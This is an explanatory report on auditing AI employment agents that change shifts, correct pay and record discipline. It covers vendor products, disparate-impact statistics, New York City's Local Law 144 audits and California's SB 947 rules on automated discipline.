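# Auditing AI agents that schedule, pay and discipline employees

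## What employment agents do and what an audit looks for

An employment agent is an AI system, usually a language model connected to an employer's software, that carries out personnel tasks by itself. It might move a shift, correct a pay slip, record a late arrival or draft a warning letter. Employers have used software for these tasks for decades, but older programs either followed fixed rules or left a manager to make the change. Linklaters' *The rise of the digital employee*, a law firm's note on employment risk, defines AI agents more broadly as systems that accomplish specific goals with limited supervision.

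An audit of an employment agent checks whether it treats workers correctly and whether it treats some groups of workers worse than others. The basic unit is the action, a recorded step by the agent that changes something for a worker. Actions of the same kind, such as all shift changes or all pay corrections, make up an action type. A single action rarely matters much, but over a period a worker can lose hours, money, attendance points or the job itself through many actions. This combined loss is the worker's accumulated harm.

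Auditors already have a routine for hiring software. They calculate the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the highest group's rate, and apply the American four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. This routine is designed for one decision about each applicant. An agent that runs a shop's rota makes thousands of small changes, and few managers would call any one of them a decision.

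### One missed clock-out

For example, a shop worker might clock in at 9:00 on a Tuesday and forget to clock out. The timekeeping software finds a shift with a start but no end, which triggers it to pass the case to the agent, along with the employer's instructions and a list of tools. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as one that reads clock records or one that creates a block of paid time.

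The language model reaches the payroll database only through the employer's software. It writes a short structured request that names a tool and the values to put into it. The software checks that the agent has permission, runs the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. Workday, a large American seller of personnel software, describes roughly this arrangement when it says its agents combine AI reasoning with "deterministic systems and controls".

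To resolve a missed clock-out on Tuesday, the agent reads the clock records, then the rota, and finds that the shift should have ended at 17:00. It could ask the worker, pass the case to a manager, or fill the gap from the rota. If it fills the gap, it creates a time block from 9:00 to 17:00 and sends the worker a message saying that Tuesday now shows eight hours and asking for a reply if this is wrong. If the employer's policy attaches an attendance point to a missed clock-out, the agent adds the point as well. The software records all this in an action log, which stores what the agent saw, did and changed, and who approved it.

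If the worker in fact stayed until 17:40 and never reads the message, she has lost 40 minutes' pay and picked up a point.

The worker is invented, but vendors already sell the tools such an agent would use. In Workday's release notes for its AI products (2026), the entry for 23 October alone lists tools named `view_time_clock_events`, `create_time_blocks`, `delete_time_blocks`, `request_shift_swap` and `request_payroll_input`. A September entry explains how an administrator can switch off individual tools. What an agent may do therefore depends partly on its settings. *Agentic AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the American employment law firm Littler, advises employers to treat autonomy as "a deliberate design decision".

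A tool that scores résumés works differently. Workday also sells one, the Talent Acquisition Agent, which finds and grades candidates and, according to Workday, leaves the hiring decision to recruiters. Because each applicant gets a grade, and a higher grade is better, an auditor can compare grades across groups.

The missed clock-out is harder to measure because the same task changed both pay and a disciplinary record, which are in different units. For other types of action, it isn't obvious which outcome is good, since moving a shift from Sunday to Saturday may please one worker and leave another without childcare. The agent will also read today's attendance point next month, when it handles the next late arrival. And an agent that wrongly leaves an underpayment alone has taken no action, but the worker is still short of money.

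### How far employers have let agents act

Agents have gone furthest in scheduling. In September 2025 Workday (2025) listed a Frontline Agent, which handles staffing changes, among agents that customers could already use, at least in early access. Workday now sells this kind of work under another name, and its product page, *Workforce Management Agent*, advertises automatic handling of shift swaps, with an alert to managers "for final approval only when needed". An auditor would want to know who decides when approval is needed. In the 2025 release, Workday credited the Frontline Agent with cutting managers' time on staffing changes by up to 90%, and on the product page it claims a flat 90% for schedule changes. Both figures come from the vendor, and neither shows how many swaps go through without human review.

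Workday's *2026R1* release material describes a new Shift Replacement Agent in the company's scheduling software. Futurum's analyst note *Can Workday's AI-Driven Frontline Suite Disrupt WFM for Retail and Hospitality?* describes managers who approve timesheets in bulk and fill empty shifts by automated text message.

Workday's competitor UKG has been more cautious, at least in scheduling. Nucleus Research's *UKG Spring Global Analyst Day 2026 updates* (2026) put the launch of UKG's live scheduling product in the first quarter of 2026. The product warns a manager about a gap in cover or a looming overtime bill and recommends a fix. *UKG adds real-time tools for frontline workforce control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that UKG intends the new features to support AI agents in future.

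Payroll agents are similar. In May, UKG (2026) introduced a payroll product that compares the current payroll with up to five years of earlier ones, looks for the causes of odd results and helps staff correct pay slips through a chat window. It can also run the whole payroll cycle, with an administrator reviewing and approving the work at certain points.

Some of what vendors describe has not reached employers. At its October 2026 conference, Workday presented "autopilot" agents that run continuously in the background and handle hiring, payroll, accounting and compliance. Whiting (2026), in *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup*, reports that the hiring agent was then open to early adopters. According to a headline of the same day among Workday's *Press Releases*, people who use Workday through the chatbot Claude confirm every change. One vendor can thus offer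 both supervised and largely unattended access to the same personnel records.

The US government is further behind. In April 2026, Workday announced an agent for federal personnel action requests, the paperwork for changing a civil servant's job or pay (Workday, 2026). FedScoop reports that the agent is expected to be available in March 2027.

There is little evidence on how AI agents discipline employees, and apart from a dismissal at Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent, it comes mostly from prototypes. The most detailed is *D-AI*, a test console built by the outsourcing company Sutherland and filled with sample data. When a manager emails a report of a breach, the system matches it to one of 29 scenarios, including excessive tardiness and failure to turn up, and retrieves the employee's history. It can then draft a warning, or weigh the evidence and propose a verdict. The chair of the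 hearing accepts or rejects the verdict, and a personnel officer must sign it off. Lighter steps have fewer checks. For counselling and verbal warnings, the system generates the text directly and nobody has to upload a signed document. Nothing in the console shows that Sutherland uses it on real staff. Blocks' *Employee Warning Notice*, an agent that drafts warnings for lateness and similar problems, is labelled a community demo.

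It is harder to say how many employers have switched any of this on. Law (2026) reports in *Workday Launches Sana AI Agent Platform to Automate HR and Finance Workflows* that in March 2026 Workday opened its Self-Service Agent, which has more than 300 skills, to over 11,500 customers. *Workday Debuts Its Sana AI Agents For Clients* (Trend Hunter, 2026) reports that by late May more than 4,000 clients were using the company's Sana agents, which include the Self-Service Agent. But a client counts as a user even if its staff only ask the agent how much holiday they have left.

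Surveys are no more precise. Littler (2026) surveyed more than 300 American executives, in-house lawyers and personnel staff for a report published in May, and 54% said their organisation used AI in human resources, which includes AI of every kind, such as résumé screening and chatbots. 45% worried about lawsuits over discrimination or bias, and 41% had limited the use of AI for certain functions or decisions.

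Thousands of employers appear to have software that could change a shift or a timesheet, though a person still seems to approve many of those changes. No published figures separate the approved changes from the rest. Agents that discipline staff are at an earlier stage.

### Discrimination with and without intent

Discrimination law protects people from being treated worse because of certain characteristics, such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. A protected group is a set of people who share one of these characteristics.

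Intentional discrimination is the simpler case. An employer treats a worker worse because of a protected characteristic, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. A manager who instructs an agent to keep older staff off the evening tills has discriminated intentionally through the agent. The case is less clear when nobody gave such an instruction but the language model responds differently to a name that it associates with one ethnic group. The worker has been treated worse because of ethnicity, but it is hard to identify a person who intended it.

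Adverse impact, also called disparate impact in US law, is a substantially worse outcome for one protected group under a practice that is neutral on its face, whether or not the employer intended it. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even if the company had good intentions.

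An employment agent can disadvantage a religious group with a rule that looks fair. Suppose it offers every open shift by text message and gives the shift to whoever replies first. If most of the messages go out on Saturdays, workers who keep a Saturday Sabbath will get fewer extra hours, even though the agent has no data on anyone's religion.

An audit finds and measures a gap of this kind, but the gap alone does not settle the legal question. In the United States, an employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the worker can answer that a less harmful alternative would have served as well. In Britain, employers can be liable under the Equality Act 2010 for discriminatory outcomes that nobody intended. Linklaters describes this liability as strict, but an employer may still justify a neutral practice as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.

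Linklaters also warn that an agent can gradually become biased as it learns on the job. Language models do not normally retrain themselves on their own actions, so changes that other people make to the agent are the greater risk. A Workday headline from May 2026 announced that Google's Gemini would become the default model for Sana. A customer who tested the agent in April would have to check whether the result still held in June.

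### Biased actions and plain errors

A biased action is one the agent would have taken differently if the worker had belonged to another group and everything relevant to the case had stayed the same. A plain error, such as the 40 missing minutes in the clock-out case, is an action that contradicts the facts or the employer's own rules, whoever the worker is.

Attendance offers a more serious example. HR Cloud's *AI Absence Management Software* points out that the American Family and Medical Leave Act covers some unplanned absences, which employers may not count against workers. If an agent has only the record "absent, no notice" and adds a point for a covered absence, that breaks the law even if the agent never considers which group the worker belongs to.

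The sample case in Sutherland's console contains errors of this sort. Its investigation summary lists a clean record in the employee's favour, but its verdict treats the breach as a repeat offence and recommends termination. The termination letter is dated three days before the hearing it cites. These are made-up documents in a demonstration, so they don't show how often the system makes mistakes. But an auditor could catch both errors by reading one file closely, without comparing groups.

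An audit needs to check an agent's actions against the facts and the rules, and also compare how the agent treats different groups. If a handbook lets a supervisor excuse delays of up to ten minutes, an agent can follow it every time and still excuse one group more often than another. Each disciplinary point it issues is valid by itself, so the bias shows only when groups are compared. But comparing groups won't catch an agent that cuts ten minutes from everyone's pay.

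### An invented retailer

This example and its numbers are invented. A retailer has 1,000 hourly workers, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. The groups can be any two that the law protects from unequal treatment, such as men and women. The retailer's employment agent changes shifts, corrects pay and records attendance points. It takes about 50 actions per worker a year, or about 50,000 in all, with 30,000 on group A and 20,000 on group B. A worker who collects ten points within a year loses their job.

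Fifty actions a year is about one a week. Workday's announcement of its federal agent describes an agency of 10,000 employees that processes around 5,000 personnel requests a month, or six per employee a year. But those are formal changes to a job or pay, and an hourly worker's shifts and timesheets change far more often.

In this set-up, an error that the agent makes at the same rate in both groups can still affect one group more. Suppose the agent wrongly gives a point for one in every 20 absences that family-leave law protects, whichever group the worker is in. The 600 workers in group A take two such absences a year on average, and the 400 workers in group B take four. Group A then has 1,200 protected absences and 60 wrongful points a year, while group B has 1,600 protected absences and 80 wrongful points, which is twice as many points per worker.

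The extra point changes nothing that year for most of those workers, but it means dismissal for someone who already has nine. That person's point looks the same in the action log as the other 139.

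## How a bias audit of a hiring algorithm works

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to have it audited independently every year. The auditor compares the software's results by race and sex, and the employer publishes a summary. The city enacted the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded, New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial software. The law does not cover scheduling, pay or discipline. The audit's calculations come from older federal guidance on adverse impact, which applies to far more than software.

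### Which tools and decisions count

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". CIO Dive quotes the definition, which covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to issue "simplified output, including a score, classification or recommendation". The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

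Whether a hiring tool such as Workday's Talent Acquisition Agent needs an audit depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two firms buy the same résumé scorer. One interviews whoever gets the 20 highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other tells its recruiters to weigh the score equally with experience and references, so it doesn't. If those recruiters are busy and read only the top of the list, nobody outside the firm can tell, and *Null Compliance* points out that the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's view of its own software.

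The law applies only if the decision is about hiring or promotion and the tool plays a part in moving candidates forward or screening them out. It does not cover software that only books interviews. The job must be in New York City or, if it is remote, report mainly to an office there.

The legal duty falls on the employer, although most employers lease these tools from a vendor. Usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the vendor's code or training data. The auditor therefore works from data on who applied and the tool's result for each applicant.

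### Whose data the auditor uses

An auditor normally starts with historical data, which are records of the tool's use on real candidates. These can come from several employers that use the tool. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The audit must then include the reason for doing so, according to a guide to the rules from ADP TotalSource (2026), a personnel-services company.

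Pooling data from several employers gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide one employer's results. In a hypothetical case, a retailer's tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another. At the other employers in the pool, the tool selects 450 of 900 applicants from the first group and 430 of 900 from the second. The pooled selection rates are therefore 50% (500 of 1,000) and 45% (450 of 1,000). The retailer can post these figures on its website even though its applicants in the second group were selected at less than half the rate of those in the first.

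In *Auditing the Audits*, the fullest study of the law, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. When a report pooled data from several employers, they often couldn't work out how much came from the employer that posted it.

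Some audits used test data that could not show whether the hiring tool was biased. One generated applicants' scores with a random-number function instead of the hiring tool, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

### Groups, rates and the impact ratio

The auditor sorts candidates into the race, ethnicity and sex categories that large American employers already use in an annual federal workforce report, the EEO-1. There are two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, which give 14 combinations, such as Asian women or Black men. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied, which gives the selection rate, and then compares it with the highest rate:

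Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 500 people in group A apply and the tool selects 250, while 200 people in group B apply and it selects 80. Group A's selection rate is 250/500, or 0.50, and group B's is 80/200, or 0.40. Group A has the highest rate, so its impact ratio is 1, and group B's is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

Combinations of race and sex matter because gaps between these groups can cancel out when race and sex are measured separately. If a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women, then men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. But the impact ratio for Black men and for white women is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. In the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues found ratios below 0.80 only in comparisons by race or by race and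 sex together, not by sex alone.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In practice, this often removes Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants from the results. The law also does not cover age or disability.

Many tools score candidates but don't select them. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates in the same way.

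Few employers interview the top half of their applicants, so an audit that divides scores at the median can miss differences in who gets interviewed. If, among the same 700 people, 250 of the 500 in group A and 100 of the 200 in group B score above the median, both scoring rates are 0.50. The impact ratio is then 1, and the published audit shows no difference between the groups. But if the employer interviews only the 70 highest scorers, of whom 60 belong to group A and 10 to group B, the interview rates are 12% and 5%, a ratio of 0.42.

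Finally, the employer posts a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies as long as it publishes the number, though it may well be breaking federal law.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines are part of the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can respond to this evidence by validating the procedure, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance.

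Group B's ratio of exactly 0.80 meets the threshold, but it would have fallen below if the tool had selected 79 people instead of 80.

Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's behaviour discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if it is based on small numbers. The agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, and usually examine its parts only if the whole process shows adverse impact. A New York audit, by contrast, tests a single tool and doesn't cover what recruiters and other software do before and after it is used.

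The four-fifths rule raises too many false alarms in small samples. National Law Review gives the example of a height requirement that 6 of 10 women and 16 of 20 men meet. The impact ratio is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, which is below the 0.80 threshold. If one more woman had been tall enough, the ratio would have been 0.875, which passes.

Chance alone can produce a gap like that. If an employer tossed a fair coin to decide whether to select each applicant from a group of 10 women and 20 men, the impact ratio would fall below 0.80 for one sex or the other about 54% of the time. With 200 women and 500 men, that would happen only about 1% of the time.

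In very large samples, the four-fifths rule can miss real differences. Suppose a tool selects 25,000 of 50,000 applicants in group A and 9,000 of 20,000 in group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.90, so the tool passes. But at group A's rate, the tool would have selected another 1,000 people from group B, and a gap that large is almost certainly not due to chance. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, which examined the rule soon after the agencies introduced it, shows that it can lead to large errors of both kinds, missing real differences and flagging ones that are due to chance.

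The result also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or failures. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 94% of another, the impact ratio is 0.96. But the failure rates are 2% and 6%, so people in the second group are three times as likely to fail.

### What a significance test adds

A significance test asks how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups really had the same prospects. In the main example, the tool selected 330 of 700 applicants overall, or 47%. If everyone had that chance, the gap between a group of 500 and a group of 200 would still vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points:

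√(0.471 × 0.529 × (1/500 + 1/200)) = 0.042

The actual gap is 10 points, or about 2.4 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 60 samples. Some American courts treat a gap of two or more standard deviations as significant, a test they borrowed from a Supreme Court case about racial bias in jury selection. So the tool in the main example narrowly satisfies the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test.

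| Selected in group A | Selected in group B | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 250 of 500 | 80 of 200 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 25,000 of 50,000 | 9,000 of 20,000 | 0.90 | 12.0 |
| 25,000 of 50,000 | 9,800 of 20,000 | 0.98 | 2.4 |

The height requirement in the top row fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is not statistically significant. Thirty people are too few to tell whether the requirement is fair. If the same percentages held for 30 women and 60 men, the gap would reach two standard deviations. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines let the agencies look at results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere.

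The bottom row shows the opposite weakness. With 70,000 applicants, a gap of one percentage point is as statistically significant as a gap of ten points among 700. The test measures how confident an auditor can be that a difference exists, not whether it is big enough to matter. An auditor therefore needs the impact ratio, the test and the number of people affected. Local Law 144 requires the ratio but not a significance test.

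### Whether the Guidelines still stand

The Guidelines still appear to be in force in early December 2026, but probably not for much longer. In July, the EEOC's published agenda listed two plans to withdraw them. According to Ogletree, an employment law firm, one would remove the guidance on adverse impact and validation. Final action on it was planned for November, and it would take effect in January 2027. The other would end the duty to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity, and must first go out for public comment.

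In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the withdrawal of the guidance to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have followed yet.

The Justice Department found that the EEOC's Guidelines push employers towards another kind of discrimination by effectively pressuring them to consider race in hiring and promotion, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.

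Withdrawing the Guidelines would not make adverse impact lawful, because the rule against it is in the Civil Rights Act. Workers and state agencies could still sue under that rule, but employers would lose the federal government's standard method of defending a test that has an adverse impact. Ogletree says it is unclear whether courts would keep using the Guidelines' principles, and advises employers to keep their records.

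New York's formula would also remain in force, because it is part of the city's own rule. But the rule takes its racial and ethnic categories from the EEO-1 report, and on 21 July the EEOC (2026) voted to propose abolishing that report. If the EEOC abolishes it, the city's auditors will be using categories from a discontinued form.

### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They recorded whether they could find an audit or a notice about automated tools. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

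The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It might also have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it after seeing the results. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

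Employers have a financial incentive not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a poor ratio gives a lawyer a starting point for one.

Gerchick and colleagues also found very few audits. The audits came from 31 organisations and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. None of them dealt only with promotion, so the public record has very little on how these tools treat existing employees.

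Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.80. A full audit of one tool can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ones can leave half the audits with at least one. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown, such as all the results by race for one tool, as a single set, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.80. In 41% of those sets, a group of non-white applicants had fallen below four-fifths of the rate for white applicants, while the rest showed no clear pattern.

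Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how hiring software treats people in general, because employers decide whether their tools are covered, and those with bad results have the most reason not to disclose them.

In 83% of audits, the auditors also reported that they did not know some applicants' race or sex. In several, they did not know it for more than half of the applicants. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratio, but the law requires them to state how many they left out.

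To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the best and worst cases for each group. They assumed that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question, and that the tool selected either all of them or none. Suppose another 100 people had applied in the main example without giving their group. Group B's selection rate could then range from 80/300 (27%) to 180/300 (60%). Measured against group A's 50%, the impact ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.20.

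The researchers could calculate a worst case for some of the published ratios, and 70% of those could have been below 0.80. They accept that the worst-case assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that the applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%, which is more realistic and still high.

In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. In 62%, the researchers couldn't find which jobs the tool was for, and in 86% they couldn't find when the employer had started to use it, although the law requires employers to disclose it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some underlying results, though readers had no way of knowing this.

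The law also makes it hard to track a tool over time. The researchers could find 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

Even so, some of the companies made strong claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. Another audit marked every result green, although it used only test data. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

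### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit (2024-N-6) of how well DCWP enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

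DCWP missed most of the problems that state auditors found at the same 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, published by a technology firm, reports that DCWP found one problem and the auditors found at least 17. One company can have several problems, so this doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 were breaking the law.

Complaints did not make up for the weak checks, because the city had received only two. When state auditors made 12 test calls to see how the city handled complaints, it routed only three correctly.

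Job seekers can hardly complain about software they have never heard of, which may explain why there were only two complaints in a city with millions of workers. The Comptroller's office made this point in a statement that the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DCWP had trouble spotting violations, especially when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, so applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. As a result, employers that publish no audit are harder to catch than those that publish an imperfect one.

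Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They expect stricter and more structured enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The rules do not seem to have changed. In July 2026, DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still showed the version that took effect on 5 July 2023. Under it, an employer that decides its software is not covered can still publish nothing, and the city has little means of finding out.

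## Which laws reach scheduling, pay and discipline

Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion. Other laws govern what software may do to current employees' shifts, pay and disciplinary records. Some forbid discrimination in any part of the job but don't specify how employers should check for it. Others require a notice or a human reviewer, usually only when a decision is serious enough. Most of an employment agent's actions are small, so how many of them trigger these requirements depends largely on each law's threshold for seriousness.

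### California's Senate Bill 947

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls it the first such law in the United States in the press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

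The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, defines an automated decision system in much the same words as New York City's law, including the phrase "simplified output". The output must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people, and calculators and databases do not qualify. This wording fits a résumé scorer better than an agent that edits a rota, but the bill also counts "decisions" as output, so an agent that adds an attendance point probably qualifies.

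If the employer relies on the system "primarily" rather than solely, a person must corroborate the result. The reviewer can use the data that went into the result or other information, such as a manager's evaluation, the personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. If the system played a smaller part, the employer has no duty to review the result or send a notice, but the text doesn't define how much reliance counts as "primarily".

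A reviewer may check a result against the same data that produced it. Suppose a worker with nine points misses a shift for a reason that family-leave law protects. The agent reads "absent, no notice" and adds a tenth point. The reviewer opens the attendance record, finds the same entry and counts ten points. The matching count arguably corroborates the result, although nobody has opened the leave request that would have saved her job.

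When the employer tells her she has lost her job, it must also give her a separate written notice, in plain language, that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice also names someone she can contact and tells her that retaliation is illegal. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. An employer might offer "ten attendance points since January", but she needs the date and reason for each point to find any that are wrong.

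The bill doesn't define "disciplinary decision", so it is also unclear whether adding one attendance point counts as one. If it does, an agent that adds points without a person's involvement breaks the law every time. An employer might argue that points are only record-keeping and that discipline starts with a warning. On that reading, the agent can add nine points by itself, and a person reviews them only at the tenth, when most of the evidence is months old.

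Some of the bill's bans apply beyond discipline. An employer may not use an automated system to break any labour, safety, employment or civil-rights law, to infer a worker's protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. The hypothetical retailer's agent wrongly added 140 points in a year for absences that family-leave law protects. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so the retailer would owe $70,000 if each point counts as a violation.

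The ban on inferring protected status could also affect audits, because employers that don't know their workers' race sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses. Software that does this only for an audit may fall outside the definition, since it doesn't help anyone make decisions about workers, but the bill has no explicit exception for audits.

The bill lets the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce its rules. Once they show that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The Commissioner and prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, which could far exceed the $500 penalty. The bill does not let workers sue for damages themselves, though a general California statute may let them sue for the penalties on the state's behalf.

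A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement if the agreement sets pay and conditions and protects workers from "algorithmic management". Some aviation and defence work is also exempt.

### What California left out

SB 947 is the second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. SB 7 would have covered much more of an agent's daily work. The text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to keep a list of all automated systems they used for "employment-related decisions", and to notify affected workers at least 30 days before first using one. Those decisions included any that materially affected pay, hours and schedules, so an agent that only moved shifts could have triggered both duties.

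In his veto message, included in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom objected that the notices would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". The law firm Fisher Phillips takes this phrase to include basic scheduling software, though Newsom doesn't mention scheduling in the message. He also opposed the bill's ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because ratings can help employers reward good staff. He wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy rules worked.

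Employers had made much the same argument. In *Veto Request*, a letter to the governor, state senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 would regulate low-risk uses and cases where a person was already involved, while letting unions opt out through bargaining. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), welcomed the veto of what it called a "sweeping approach".

Unions argued that employers were handing over decisions that only a person should make. "Bosses should have souls," said Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions (BenefitsPRO, 2025). McNerney counted more than 550 "bossware" products on the market and warned that some systems had led to mistaken firings.

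*SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes the arguments that supporters and opponents repeated over the bill. Supporters cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé website, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers let AI make final decisions without human input. The survey doesn't show how many workers those decisions affected. Opponents, led by CalChamber, predicted compliance costs and lawsuits, and warned that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias.

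The same analysis describes a case that the final law handles poorly. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and those penalties cost them a bonus. SB 947 would require a person to check the penalties only if they counted as discipline. SB 7 would at least have required that the drivers be told in advance that the cameras affected their pay.

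The bill also lost protections as it moved through the legislature. In early June 2026 it still limited how employers could use an individual worker's data to set pay, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Later that month it still required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", rather than corroboration, and gave workers a copy of their data from the past 12 months. That copy would have been far more useful than a description to a worker whose harm had built up over a year. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version also let workers sue for damages.

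The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) still declared victory. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that CalChamber opposed the bill because of its costs and potential penalties.

The privacy rules that Newsom wanted to wait for now cover some of what was dropped from SB 947. The California Privacy Protection Agency issued them for businesses above certain size or data thresholds. They apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a "significant decision", which in employment includes decisions about pay, suspension, dismissal and the allocation of work. The rules therefore probably cover an agent that fills shifts by itself. They don't apply if a manager who understands the output reviews each shift and has the power to change it. Businesses that already use software to make these decisions must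 comply by 1 January 2027.

Under these rules, the employer must notify workers before using the software, explain its results on request and write a risk assessment. Workers can sometimes opt out, but not if the employer uses the software only to allocate work or set pay, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception needs some evidence that its agent treats groups equally, but the rules don't prescribe a test.

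### Discrimination rules with no minimum size

California's civil-rights rules on automated decision systems apply to both shift changes and dismissals. They took effect on 1 October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). The rules cover any computational process that makes, or helps a person make, a decision about an "employment benefit", which includes pay and any other favourable condition of the job. Employers may not use such a system to discriminate, including through adverse impact.

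The rules don't require testing, but they make it useful evidence in court. A judge can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, what it found and what it did next. An employer that has changed its agent's language model since the last test would struggle to show that its testing was up to date. An employer that tested only its résumé scorer would have no evidence about bias in how it schedules shifts.

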